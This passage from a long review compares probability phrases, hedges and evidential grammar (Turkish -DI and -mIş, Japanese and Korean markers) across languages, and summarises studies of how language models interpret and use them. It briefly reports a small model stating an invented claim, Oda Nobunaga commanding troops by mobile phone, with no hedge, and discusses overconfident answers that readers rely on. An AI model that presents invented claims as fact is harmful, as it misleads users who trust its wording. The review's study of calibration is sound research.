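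In a second task, the same people saw a partly coloured grid and chose a phrase to describe it. For a grid with 40 orange tiles, the Arabic speakers chose 15 different phrases and the Mandarin speakers chose seven. In every language, the values people drew for a phrase were more extreme than the values they used it to describe. For example, they coloured very few tiles for "almost no chance", but chose that phrase for grids with more orange tiles than they had drawn. A writer and a reader of the same language can therefore understand a phrase differently, even if they would give the same answers in both tasks.

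### Climate reports in English and Chinese

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, officially defines its probability phrases. "Likely" means a probability above 66 per cent, and "very likely" one above 90 per cent. The IPCC publishes its reports in six languages, so translators have had to find equivalents for these phrases.

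Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, tested seven of the phrases on 110 psychology students in London and 84 in Jinan, a city in eastern China. They asked what probability an expert would mean by each phrase. They then repeated the test with 80 people in Hyde Park and 105 in a park in Jinan. The Chinese phrases came from the IPCC's own 2007 translation, which mistranslated "unlikely" as *bù kěnéng*, "impossible". About half of the Chinese students gave that phrase a probability of zero, and the researchers replaced it with a better translation for the main comparison.

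Students in both countries read the phrases as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, especially in China. For the six phrases other than "about as likely as not", the British students' answers were on average 32 percentage points away from 50, and the Chinese students' answers were 20 points away. Only 37 per cent of the British students and 6 per cent of the Chinese students ranked all seven phrases in the IPCC's order. The Chinese students' median answer was the same for "likely" and "about as likely as not".

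The pattern was less uniform in the parks, where British participants gave "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely" numbers closer to 50 than Chinese participants did. One woman in London said she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded very positive. The participants saw the phrases without climate context or the IPCC's table of meanings, so readers of a report might do better.

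A larger survey, led by the psychologist David Budescu, suggests that many people would still misread the IPCC's probability phrases. According to FERN's news report *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27 per cent of 10,000 people in 24 countries interpreted the phrases as the IPCC does. Fordham University reported that the vast majority put "very likely" at around 70 per cent. Misreading the official phrases is therefore common across countries, and the Chinese results show an additional problem with particular words.

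### From "likely" to *kěnéng*

The IPCC's Chinese report translates "likely" as *kěnéng*. The table compares how readers understand the two words. All figures except the IPCC's are medians.

| Phrase | Whose figure | Probability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| likely | IPCC definition | above 66 |
| likely | English study of 1967 | 75 |
| *kěnéng* | students in Jinan | 50 |
| *kěnéng* | people in a Jinan park | 50 |
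| *hěn kěnéng* ("very likely") | both Jinan groups | 70 |

A typical English reader would take "likely" to mean about 75 per cent, and a typical Chinese reader would take *kěnéng* to mean about 50. These figures come from studies 46 years apart that used different methods. But the icon arrays, where both groups did the same task, gave similar differences of 22 points between "probable" and *kěnéng* and 24 between "likely" and *huòxǔ*. A translator would preserve the probability of "likely" better with *hěn kěnéng*, which literally means "very likely", but would then need a stronger phrase for "very likely".

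The difference also matters for judging whether a model's wording is calibrated. Suppose 75 per cent of the answers that a model marks with "likely" are right. English readers will generally trust these answers about as much as they should. If the model's Mandarin answers are equally accurate and it marks them with *kěnéng*, Chinese readers will trust them too little. If only half of the Mandarin answers are right, *kěnéng* conveys their accuracy well, and a program that scored it as "likely" would wrongly report that the model was overconfident. Rathi and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having people rate the markers separately in each language.

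### How models read the phrases

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, gave models short statements such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked for the probability that the event would happen. They combined 15 statements with 17 probability phrases. They tested GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in English and Chinese. They tested ERNIE-4, which the Chinese company Baidu trained mainly on Chinese text, only in Chinese.

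To compare two sets of answers, the researchers sorted them into 20 bins, each five percentage points wide, and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log( P(i) / Q(i) ).

Here P(i) and Q(i) are the shares of answers in bin *i* in the two sets. Identical distributions have a divergence of 0. If one set is split evenly between two bins and the other is split 80 to 20 between the same bins, the divergence is 0.22 with natural logarithms. The formula ignores the distance between bins, so the result is the same whether they are next to each other or 50 points apart. The researchers therefore also compared the medians and tested whether one set of answers tended to be higher.

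Switching the prompt from English to Chinese moved the median for "highly likely" by 10 points in both GPT models. The median for "very good chance" moved by 15 points in GPT-3.5 and 10 in GPT-4, and the median for "we doubt" moved by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4. Translation is a likely cause of the shift for "we doubt". The usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huáiyí*, can also mean "suspect", and "we suspect that they will launch first" suggests a fairly high probability. "We doubt" was also the only phrase on which ERNIE-4's answers diverged widely from those of human readers.

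The human readers were 123 people who had rated the English phrases in an earlier survey. GPT-4's English median differed from theirs by 15 points for "likely" and 10 for "probable", but matched it for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". Tang and colleagues had no Chinese readers to compare the models with, so they could not tell which differences between the languages were errors. Even a model that understood each language as its speakers do would give different numbers for "probable" and *kěnéng*.

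Tang and colleagues' sample prompt for *kěnéng* actually contains *hěn kěnéng*, and Harris and colleagues' Chinese readers put the two phrases 20 points apart. If the same substitution occurred in the experiment, the models were given *hěn kěnéng* instead of *kěnéng*.

Two papers from 2026 test newer models or larger sets of phrases, but only in English. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 phrases expresses. They presented the phrases without example statements because Belem and colleagues had found that models give a phrase a higher number when they treat the statement containing it as true. This effect was much larger in models than in people, and it could also have influenced Tang and colleagues' results.

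On average, the 19 models put the phrases in the same order as people in 20 earlier studies. They tended to give higher numbers than people, except for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 per cent for models and 37 for people. The models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to 96, compared with 85 for people. These results suggest that current models understand English probability words roughly as English speakers do, but they don't show whether the same is true of Chinese *kěnéng* or German *wahrscheinlich*.

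A model may still use a word differently from how it interprets it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human ratings of 115 English markers and used them to turn the markers in GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-V3.1's answers into confidence scores. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where the scores were worse than chance.

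### Whether a fixed table would help

A developer could try to solve the problem with a table that gives each phrase a probability and matches it with equally strong phrases in other languages. Rakotondravony and colleagues suggest something similar, pairing phrases by the number of tiles people draw instead of by their dictionary meaning. Such a table would pair "likely" with *hěn kěnéng*, which would remove much of the average gap between English and Mandarin.

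Willems and colleagues consider a fixed table matching phrases to percentages unworkable even within Dutch. People disagree too much about most phrases, and separate tables for different groups would not help because even statisticians disagree among themselves. Context also matters, since the average for the same phrase differed by up to 25 points even across sentences chosen to be neutral. An accurate table would also look inconsistent, with "likely" at 75 per cent and "unlikely" at 16. Moving "unlikely" to 25 would make the two add up to 100 but would misstate how people understand the word.

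The first objection also limits how well a table can match phrases between languages. In Harris and colleagues' student groups, the middle half of the answers for a phrase spanned 26 points on average in China and 13 in Britain. Even if a translator matched the medians exactly, half of the Chinese readers' interpretations would still fall outside a range about 26 points wide.

Duan and colleagues propose a different kind of table, fitted to each model. Their method, VOCAL, gives every marker a score *c* based on how often the model is right when it uses that marker. If *k* of *n* answers with a single marker are right, the method minimises

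−k · log c − (n − k) · log(1 − c),

which gives c = k/n, the share of right answers. A further step pulls the scores of similar phrases together, so that rare ones don't depend on a few answers. This improves the confidence scores, but readers don't see the table and will go on interpreting "likely" as they always have. A developer would also have to build a new table for each language, and Liu and Cohan's results suggest that it might not carry over from one task to another.

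Willems and colleagues recommend giving a number instead of the phrase or along with it, and Harris and colleagues also want numbers beside the IPCC's phrases. FERN reported that in the survey Budescu led, correct readings rose from 27 to only 40 per cent when people saw the numerical meanings. Readings in different languages also became more similar. Budescu (2016) proposed also letting IPCC authors narrow the standard range where the evidence allows, for example by writing "Likely (65%–75%)" instead of a default of 60 to 85 per cent.

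A chat model could do the same, but its numbers would also have to be right. In Xue and colleagues' tests, the percentages GPT-3.5 stated matched its accuracy much less closely in Thai than in English.

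## Languages whose grammar marks how the speaker knows

A writer who finds "likely" too vague can leave it out or give a percentage, but a Turkish writer must use one of two past-tense endings, -DI or -mIş, in every reference to the past, as Ozturk and Papafragou (2011) note in *Children's Acquisition of Evidentiality*. The capital letters stand for sounds that change to fit the word, so "came" is *geldi* or *gelmiş*.

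To choose the right ending, a writer has to keep track of how she learned of each event. Meriçli, in *Indirect Evidence in Denotation & Discourse*, gives the example of a man called Hakan who has come home early. A speaker who has only seen his briefcase in the living room, or who heard the news from his sister, would say *Hakan eve erken gelmiş*. *Geldi* would be misleading in both cases. The ending -mIş also appears in sentences about the present. *İnek hasta* means "the cow is sick", and a speaker who heard this from someone else, or inferred it from the cow's behaviour, would say *İnek hastaymış*.

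In a question, the speaker chooses the ending that fits the evidence they expect the other person to have. A mother asks the babysitter *Hande yoğurdunu bitirdi mi?*, "Did Hande finish her yogurt?", because the babysitter was there. When the father comes home, he asks the mother the same question with *bitirmiş*, because she can only know the answer from the babysitter. If he wrongly assumes she was there and uses *bitirdi*, she switches to *bitirmiş* in her answer, *Bakıcıya sordum, bitirmiş*, "I asked the babysitter, and she did finish it."

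### Source, commitment or both

Linguists disagree about whether these endings mark the source of a claim, the speaker's commitment to its truth, or both. Those who think they mark source point out that -mIş need not express doubt, since a speaker can say *hastaymış* on the word of a farmer she fully trusts. *The interface of evidentials and epistemics in Turkish* draws on research into how children learn the endings, and concludes that evidentiality in Turkish is distinct from epistemic modality. It treats -DI as a neutral past tense, as does Meriçli, who attributes the occasional first-hand sense of -DI to its contrast with -mIş.

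Turkish speakers can state a well-known fact without -mIş even if they did not witness it. Atatürk, Turkey's first president, was born in 1881, and speakers today say *Atatürk Selanik'te doğdu*, "Atatürk was born in Thessaloniki". A speaker who used *doğmuş* here might seem new to Turkey or seem to doubt the official history. The same speakers do use -mIş for a grandfather's birth, as in *Dedem Türkiye'de doğmuş*, "My grandfather was born in Turkey". They also generally prefer *doğmuş* for İsmet İnönü, the less familiar second president, but judgements vary.

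Meriçli explains the difference by the quality of the evidence. In his account, -mIş signals that the speaker's evidence is "at best second-best". Let E be the speaker's evidence for a claim and A the evidence that is realistically available, given what everyone knows about the world. Then -mIş is appropriate if

∀r ∈ E ∃q ∈ A: q > r,

where q > r means that q is better evidence than r. In other words, for everything the speaker has to go on, something better is available. A grandson who knows his grandfather's birthplace only from family talk could probably still find a document that he hasn't seen. Historians have already examined the records about Atatürk so thoroughly that an ordinary speaker can't expect to find anything better.

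Şener (2011), in *Semantics and Pragmatics of Evidentials in Turkish*, argues that the endings express both the speaker's source of information and their commitment to the claim. She distinguishes a -mIş for inference from a -mIş for reports, partly because they behave differently when a speaker asserts a claim together with its opposite. A single -mIş leaves the speaker uncommitted to the claim, while the doubled form, -mIş-mIş, means that the speaker does not believe it. Şener attributes this disbelief to the doubling itself, so the doubled form is weaker evidence about what the single ending means.

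In the title of her talk *Two evidentials or two commitment phrases in Turkish*, Kornfilt (2024) raises the possibility that the endings mark commitment. She compares -mIş with -DIr, a much less discussed suffix that can express an emphatic statement of fact or commitment to an educated guess.

Examples alone can hardly show whether -mIş marks the kind of source or its reliability, because the two usually vary together. A better test keeps the kind of source the same and changes only how much people trust it. If -mIş simply marks hearsay, speakers' choice of ending should not change.

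### Trusted and distrusted sources

Karakaş and Şimşek ran this test with 75 native speakers living in Turkey. Each participant completed 60 sentences with one word. Twenty sentences attributed a claim to a trustworthy source, such as the Official Gazette or a hospital notice, and twenty to a dubious one, such as an anonymous Telegram group or a passer-by. The other twenty were fillers. In a separate study, people had found the trustworthy sources more credible than the dubious ones. One pair of sentences began "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." and "According to the lady next door, the water ...". Participants could complete each sentence with *kesildi* or *kesilmiş*, both of which mean "was cut off".

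| Source | -DI | -mIş | Other | -DI as share of the two endings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 727 | 347 | 426 | 67.7 |
| Dubious | 548 | 509 | 443 | 51.8 |

The odds of -DI were about twice as high with a trustworthy source, and the result was similar when the researchers compared only sentences with matching content. Their tests seem to treat all the completions as independent, although each person gave 40, so the published p-values are probably too small. Still, a gap of 16 points across 75 people is unlikely to be due to chance.

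The result shows that hearsay does not always take -mIş. Every claim came from someone else, yet people used -DI slightly more often than -mIş even when the source was dubious. Karakaş and Şimşek interpret the shift as a sign that speakers commit more strongly to claims from sources they trust. Meriçli's account could also explain it, since an official message may be the best evidence a resident can get about the water supply, while a neighbour's remark is clearly not. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test claims from a fully trusted source about something the speaker could easily check herself, such as whether it has snowed outside. Speakers should prefer -mIş there on Meriçli's account, but -DI on a commitment account.

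### Ten models on the same task

Karakaş and Şimşek then tested ten open models on 200 sentences, half with trustworthy sources and half with dubious ones. The set included the experimental sentences from the human study. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B are general multilingual models, and most of the others are smaller models that developers trained or adapted for Turkish. Each model saw each sentence three times in three formats:

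1. Open completion asked for the verb that best fitted the blank.
2. Past-tense completion asked for a word in the past tense.
3. Forced choice offered the same verb with -DI as option A and with -mIş as option B.

The table shows the share of -DI for trustworthy sources, then for dubious ones. "Usable" is the share of outputs, or of sentences in the past-tense format, that gave one of the two endings.

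| | Open: usable (%) | Open: -DI (%) | Past tense: usable (%) | Past tense: -DI (%) | Forced choice: -DI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 71.0 | 67.7 / 51.8 | – | – | – |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.5 | 98.5 / 88.9 | 96.0 | 97.9 / 84.5 | 78.9 / 66.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Turkish | 47.2 | 98.8 / 91.9 | 91.0 | 100 / 97.8 | 60.0 / 44.0 |
| Orbita | 40.3 | 67.5 / 81.5 | 22.0 | 76.0 / 57.9 | 91.0 / 84.0 |
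| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 94.7 / 89.0 | 32.5 | 88.9 / 92.1 | 81.0 / 77.0 |
| Novus-7B | 21.3 | 98.8 / 95.8 | 28.0 | 81.8 / 91.3 | 99.0 / 98.0 |
| WiroAI-8B | 16.8 | 91.5 / 95.2 | 24.5 | 88.9 / 90.9 | 15.2 / 11.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, astrology version | 11.3 | 72.5 / 92.9 | 27.5 | 60.7 / 70.4 | 94.9 / 84.0 |
| Turkcell-7B | 1.2 | 100 / 100 | 2.0 | 100 / 100 | 97.0 / 90.0 |

Two models are missing from the table. Trendyol-7B gave no usable completions and chose -mIş every time in forced choice. GPT2-TR-10M, a tiny model, gave very few usable answers in any format.

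Gemma-3-27B provides the best evidence of sensitivity to trust. Its share of -DI was 10 to 13 points lower with dubious sources in all three formats. The p-value for open completion, 0.00007, is too low because the test counted three nearly identical runs of each sentence separately. The past-tense test counted each sentence once and gave a p-value of 0.0015. Multiplying this by seven, the number of models whose results could be compared, gives about 0.01, so the result would still be significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The Turkish version of Gemma-2 also shifted in the human direction in every format, but only slightly in past-tense completion. Orbita shifted in the opposite direction in open completion and in the human direction in the other two formats.

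Unusable answers make most of the other completion results hard to interpret. Qwen3-32B, for example, gave a usable answer for only 65 of the 200 sentences in the past-tense format. An unusable answer was not always a mistake, since 29 per cent of the human completions also had neither ending. But if a model gives usable answers to different sentences in the two groups, a difference caused by the content of those sentences could look like an effect of trust.

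When a model nearly always writes -DI, it is also hard to tell whether it distinguishes a hospital notice from a rumour. In open completion, Gemma-3-27B used -mIş in 6 per cent of its usable answers, compared with 40 per cent for the human participants.

In a forced-choice test, a model may choose an ending because of the letter that labels it. WiroAI-8B used -DI in over 90 per cent of its open completions but chose it only 13 per cent of the time when it was option A, so it may have favoured option B. Karakaş and Şimşek acknowledge that option preferences could affect this format, and swapping the two options would show how much.

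In forced choice, no model's shift remained significant after correction for multiple tests. If -DI counts as correct for trustworthy sources and -mIş for dubious ones, every model except GPT2-TR-10M scored between 50 and 58 per cent. Karakaş and Şimşek call this close to chance and conclude that there is a clear gap between people and models.

By the same scoring, however, the human participants would have been right only 58.0 per cent of the time (1,236 of 2,131 usable completions). The Turkish version of Gemma-2 also scored 58.0 per cent, and its shift of 16.0 points was almost the same as the human one. The tasks differed, because the human participants did not have a forced choice. Even so, an accuracy near 50 per cent is not a sign of failure when native speakers do little better.

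The test was also too small to reliably detect an effect as large as the one in people. With 100 sentences of each kind, a model that used -DI exactly as often as the participants would show a significant difference after the correction only about one time in three. Eight of the nine models with enough valid answers shifted in the same direction as the participants, but this is weaker evidence than eight independent results, because the models saw the same sentences and some have related origins. The clearer differences between people and models are the heavy use of -DI in open completion and the way many models' results changed with the format.

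Karakaş and Şimşek also examined attention weights in the two Gemma models, which determine how much each earlier word contributes to the next prediction. In Gemma-3-27B, attention to the phrase naming the source differed consistently between trustworthy and dubious sources. The phrases also differed in length, which alone could produce this difference.

None of the ten was a leading closed model, and the largest had 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show how current commercial assistants choose between the endings. *Human and AI Preferences in Turkish Subject Realization*, by Çinar and Karayel Çınar, compares ChatGPT 5.0 with 27 native speakers, but it tests when they leave out subject pronouns. TurBLiMP, a benchmark of 16 features of Turkish grammar, doesn't cover evidentials either.

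### Tests in other languages

Japanese requires an evidential in many statements about other people's feelings. *Watashi wa samui* means "I feel cold", but a speaker can't ordinarily say *Haha wa samui* for "My mother feels cold", because she can't feel what her mother feels. She can say *Haha wa samusō da*, "My mother seems cold". Novels are an exception, since a narrator can know what every character feels.

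Gambardella, Kojima and colleagues (2025) tested six open models of 7 to 10 billion parameters on this rule in *Inconsistent Tokenizations Cause Language Models to be Perplexed by Japanese Grammar*. They generated simple sentences about "I" and "my mother" and compared the sentences' perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a sentence a higher probability. For sentences about the mother's feelings, only Weblab-10B had a lower median perplexity with the evidential than without it. Llama 3's median was 37,000 with the evidential and 6,900 without it.

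The researchers trace much of Llama 3's difficulty to the way it divides text into tokens. When a model has no token for a character, it produces the character as a series of bytes, which makes the whole sequence very improbable. In Llama 3, this happened when adjectives ending in *-shii*, such as *kanashii* ("sad"), took the evidential. On adjectives without this problem, Llama 3 followed the rule: its median perplexity was 1,300 with the evidential and 3,900 without it. Weblab divides almost all Japanese text badly, so sentences with the evidential were at no particular disadvantage.

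Gambardella and colleagues then had instruction-following versions of Weblab and Llama 3 translate "My mother is ..." with four feelings: cold, embarrassed, lonely and in pain. They collected 100 translations of each sentence from each model. Weblab produced 206 grammatical translations out of 400, and Llama 3 produced 32. Some of Weblab's translations avoided the problem by rephrasing the sentence without an evidential. Tokenization can't explain all of the errors. Llama 3 produced no grammatical translation for "cold" or "in pain", although it splits those Japanese adjectives into tokens well, and Weblab got all 100 translations of "lonely" wrong. The paper also includes one example of GPT-4o making the same mistake, but gives no error rate for that model.

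The Korean tests concern how certain the speaker is, not how the speaker knows. In *Assessing GPT models' Sensitivity to Epistemic Meanings in Korean Periphrastic Construction*, Lee, Kang and Song (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on 1,600 sentences that combined verbs such as "wonder", "doubt" and "think" with different Korean endings, several of which mean roughly "whether". Some of these endings express weaker commitment than others. When asked to rate each sentence as 10, 50 or 90 per cent certain, the model chose 50 almost every time, even for 88 of the 100 sentences with "think".

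Some answers were closer to human judgements when the researchers described a situation and asked whether a sentence suited it. GPT-4.1 accepted 90 of the "think" sentences for a likelihood of 90 per cent and 99 of the "doubt" sentences for 10 per cent. But for "wonder" it accepted all four endings at 50 per cent and almost never accepted any at 10 or 90, while human answers were more spread out. Its answers seem to have depended on the main verb and very little on the endings. Cho's *The Interpretation of Korean Possibility Modal -ul-swu-iss* reports a similar weakness in GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The position of the Korean past-tense marker affected whether 54 speakers understood a sentence as "it may have happened" or "it could have happened but didn't", but none of the three models captured the distinction.

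No one seems to have published a test of language models on the evidentials of Bulgarian, Tibetan or Quechua. Bulgarian has special verb forms for events that the speaker did not witness, is retelling or doubts, according to *Feature-Rich Part-of-speech Tagging for Morphologically Complex Languages (2019)*. *bgGLUE*, a general Bulgarian benchmark by Hardalov, Atanasova and colleagues (2023), covers other tasks, such as fact-checking and sentiment analysis. Cuzco Quechua has separate markers for inference and conjecture. *Omnilingual MT (2026)*, a translation project for 1,600 languages, lists direct, reported and inferred evidentials among the grammatical features on which it based one of its text collections. Such a collection could provide sentences for a test, though researchers would still need native speakers to judge which form suits each context.

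### An argument about a model's own claims

No experiment settles which ending a model should use when it answers from its training. The argument for -mIş is that a model's information about past events comes only from text or inference, and the ending covers both without necessarily expressing doubt.

Turkish speakers don't use the ending -mIş for everything they have read. If a model wrote *Atatürk Selanik'te doğmuş* ("Atatürk was born in Salonica"), it would sound like someone who had only just learned this or did not trust the history books. If a model used -mIş in every answer, readers also couldn't use the ending to tell reliable answers from unreliable ones.

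The main argument for -DI is that people already use it for established facts they did not witness. A history teacher can say that İnönü *doğdu* in Izmir without anyone thinking she was present. The danger is that a model can also use -DI for something it has made up, and nothing in the verb would distinguish the claim from a fact. One of the small Japanese models that Chen and colleagues tested claimed, with no evidential or hedge, that the sixteenth-century warlord Oda Nobunaga used mobile phones to command his troops. A Turkish model could make the same claim with -DI.

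Meriçli's rule gives different answers depending on what counts as the model's evidence. If the evidence is the historical record that the training text passes on, nobody has much better evidence of Atatürk's birthplace, and -DI is right. If it is the model's own recall, which can distort that record, looking the fact up would nearly always give better evidence, and -mIş is right for any claim the model hasn't checked. People also have imperfect memories and still use -DI, which is a reason to judge by the record. But people can say they have forgotten, whereas GPT-3.5 never admitted ignorance in Krause and colleagues' trivia test.

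Another option is to combine -mIş with -DIr. Meriçli quotes an exchange on a Turkish homework forum in which one student writes that Atatürk was born (*doğmuş*) in Thessaloniki, and another confirms it with *doğmuştur*. In his analysis, the -mIş in this longer form has no evidential meaning, so the form suggests neither hearsay nor first-hand knowledge. But -DIr can mark either an emphatic fact or an educated guess, as Kornfilt notes, so a reader could easily take a model's guess for a fact.

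Naming the source in words helps the reader most, because she can check it and decide how far to trust it. A model that has retrieved a municipal notice can write "according to the municipality", but one that answers from its training usually can't trace a claim to a particular document and may name the wrong one. A writer who names the source still has to choose an ending, since Karakaş and Şimşek's participants used both after "according to". The mother who asked the babysitter sets a good example for reporting retrieved information, because she says where it came from and uses -mIş.

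On balance, a model should follow ordinary Turkish usage for the ending and express doubt separately. It could use -DI for established facts, and -mIş with a named source for reports it can't confirm. When it may be wrong, it should add a word such as *muhtemelen* ("probably") or a percentage, because speakers can use -mIş even when they are completely confident. This advice would need to change if Turkish readers took a model's use of -DI to mean that the model had checked the claim, which nobody seems to have tested.

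No one seems to have measured which endings assistants use in their own factual claims, either. *An Overview of ChatGPT’s Turkish from The Perspective of Syntax (2025)* compares the vocabulary and syntax of texts from two versions of ChatGPT. Gemma-3-27B's rare use of -mIş suggests that some models rely heavily on -DI, but Karakaş and Şimşek's sentences were reports of other people's claims. Researchers could ask assistants in Turkish about famous, obscure and invented events, count the endings, and compare the error rates of answers with -DI and -mIş. They would have to compare answers about equally well-known events, because speakers use -mIş more for obscure facts, which models are also more likely to get wrong.

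## Politeness, hedging and how readers respond

Speakers may have no doubt about what they are saying when they use the Turkish suffix -mIş or end a Japanese sentence with *to omou* ("I think"). A hedge works as a warning only if people use it more often when they are likely to be wrong. If they also hedge to be polite, readers learn less from each hedge and may come to ignore it. When Rathi and colleagues tested bilingual readers, the same people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English.

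### Firm opinions in hedged form

In *A lexical construction across a clausal boundary*, Hotta analyses the Japanese sentence ending *kana to omou*, which seems to express doubt twice. *Kana* alone at the end of a sentence means roughly "I wonder", so *Ima no seiji wa machigatte iru kana* means "I wonder if today's politics is wrong". In Hotta's analysis, adding *to omou* strengthens the sentence rather than weakening it further, because speakers use *kana to omou* as a single unit to present a definite opinion in hedged form. In 745 examples from a corpus of everyday conversation, the present-tense form was significantly associated with meetings and with talk between people who did not know each other well, situations that call for courtesy regardless of what the speaker knows.

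*Kana to omou* is also common. *Reanalyzing the "to omou" 'I think' Construction* (Endo and Hotta, 2024) counts 8,519 uses of *omou* after a quotation marker such as *to* in 200 hours of the same conversations. In 1,013 of them, *kana* comes directly before the marker. One speaker says *sore o kimete itadaita hō ga ii ka na to omoimasu*, "I think it would be better if you decided that", which sounds like tactful advice. Another says *koboreru to omou*, "I think it will spill", which is a prediction. Both use the same verb, and a listener has to judge from the situation how much doubt it expresses.

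Lauwereyns also found social motives behind Japanese hedges, and foreigners seem to pick up hedging as a social skill. *Getting over the hedge* (2013) reports that learners of Japanese hedged more often, and in more ways, after studying abroad, though they were presumably no less sure of their facts.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research showing that speakers hedge more towards someone of higher status, such as a manager, teacher or parent, and that a hedge can protect a speaker's credibility if she turns out to be wrong. A manager who knows this can allow for politeness when a junior colleague says "I think". A reader has no such relationship with a language model to help interpret its hedges. The paper warns that people may still assume that a model hedges for the same reasons as a person.

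### How courtesy weakens a warning

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. It hedges 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones. A second model gives the same answers with the same hedges, but also adds a polite hedge to half of the unhedged answers, regardless of correctness.

| Model | Hedged answers | Wrong among hedged | Unhedged answers | Wrong among unhedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
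| Hedges from doubt only | 20 | 12 (60%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Polite hedges as well | 60 | 16 (27%) | 40 | 4 (10%) |

A hedge from the first model is a strong warning, but readers learn little from the second model's hedges because 20 per cent of all its answers are wrong anyway. Its unhedged answers are as reliable as the first model's, but it gives only half as many.

Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

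P(wrong | hedge) / P(right | hedge) = [P(wrong) / P(right)] · [P(hedge | wrong) / P(hedge | right)].

The last fraction measures how informative a hedge is. It is 0.60 / 0.10 = 6 for the first model and 0.80 / 0.55 = 1.45 for the second. A value of 1 would mean that hedges give no information about errors. Readers who had learned how the second model hedges would be right to rely on its hedged answers more than on the first model's.

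### Politeness levels and models' hedging

Japanese speakers use honorific language, *keigo*, to show respect to superiors and outsiders and to speak humbly about themselves. Models might have learned polite hedges along with these forms from their training text, as the small Classical Chinese model apparently did with its courtesy formulas. They could then hedge more when asked a question in formal Japanese than when asked the same question in casual Japanese, with no change in the error rate. No one seems to have published a test of this.

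Most research on politeness and language models measures the quality of the answers. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varied the politeness of prompts in English, Chinese and Japanese and measured performance on tasks. Rathi and colleagues cite it among their sources on Japanese speakers' hedging, although it is about how people address a model. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, collected 22,500 pairs of prompts and responses from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish. Polite prompts raised average quality by up to 11 per cent, but the best tone was polite or direct in English, deferential in Hindi and assertive in Spanish. The researchers scored eight qualities, including clarity, depth and readability, but not expressed certainty, so the results don't show whether polite prompts change how much models hedge.

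Three studies examined honorifics and forms of address, but none counted hedges on factual claims. *The Honorific Effect* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 gave relatively long physics explanations, of about 325 characters, to prompts that addressed it with *-senpai* (a senior colleague) or *-shishō* (a master). *LoCar* (2026), a test of in-car assistants, found that models often confuse two polite speech levels in Korean. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) includes a Japanese test with 56 questions on each of four skills, such as choosing the right honorific verb and refusing indirectly.

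Two studies of emails are more relevant because they count softening words. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) had a model translate English emails into Japanese using three prompts. When the prompt named the audience, the model switched to family names, but the number of softeners did not rise steadily from the simplest prompt to the most detailed. Softening a request also doesn't indicate whether a claim is true. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) counts hedging words as a sign of indirectness, but defines them as words that show incomplete commitment to a claim. A study of calibration would count many of the same words as signs of doubt.

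Some evidence suggests that models hedge out of politeness in English. Mehta and colleagues cite work by Zhao and Hawkins, who found that models rely heavily on hedging and indirectness even where people prefer a friendlier approach. Researchers could test this in Japanese by asking a model the same factual questions in casual, polite and honorific language, then comparing the number of hedges and the error rate of the hedged answers. If the model hedged more in response to formal questions, and did so equally for right and wrong answers, politeness would be the likely cause.

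### An experiment with bilingual readers

To measure how readers respond, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Each person judged 30 trivia answers in English and 30 in their other language, finishing one language before starting the next. The researchers varied which language came first.

The questions came from a set of 60 very hard geography questions that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had used in an English study. Hard questions make people less likely to use their own knowledge. Google Translate produced the versions in other languages. Participants saw a question, such as "What is the capital of Malawi?", and the start of an AI's response, such as "It is most likely", without the answer. They then chose either to use the AI's response or to look up the answer later.

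The 30 responses in each language consisted of 5 hedges, 15 moderate phrases, 5 boosters and 5 plain statements. The researchers wrote the plain statements and took the rest from model output in their earlier experiment.

People relied on boosted answers 66 per cent of the time in English, 55 per cent in French, 62 per cent in German and 79 per cent in Japanese. They relied on boosted answers more than on hedged or moderate ones in every language. The French and German speakers treated hedges and moderate phrases much as they did in English. The Japanese speakers relied on all three kinds of marker more in Japanese than in English.

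### Overreliance risk

Rathi and colleagues combine these figures with the models' errors in a measure they call overreliance risk:

overreliance risk = reliance on boosted answers × overconfidence rate.

For GPT-4o in English, the chance that a boosted answer is wrong and the reader relies on it is 0.663 × 0.113, or 7.5 per cent.

| Language | Reliance on boosted answers (%) | Risk, GPT-4o (%) | Risk, Llama 3.1 70B (%) | Risk, Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
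|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3 | 7.5 | 23.6 | 25.2 |
| French | 54.5 | 8.7 | 23.4 | 34.2 |
| German | 61.9 | 9.6 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Japanese | 78.9 | 11.7 | 41.9 | 55.0 |

GPT-4o's risk in Japanese is nearly 1.6 times its risk in English, but readers' greater reliance on boosted answers accounts for less than half of the gap. If people had relied on boosted answers no more often in Japanese than in English, the Japanese risk would still have been 9.9 per cent, because more of GPT-4o's boosted answers were wrong in Japanese. The German figures for the Llama models include the suspiciously high error rates described earlier, so they are weak evidence about German readers.

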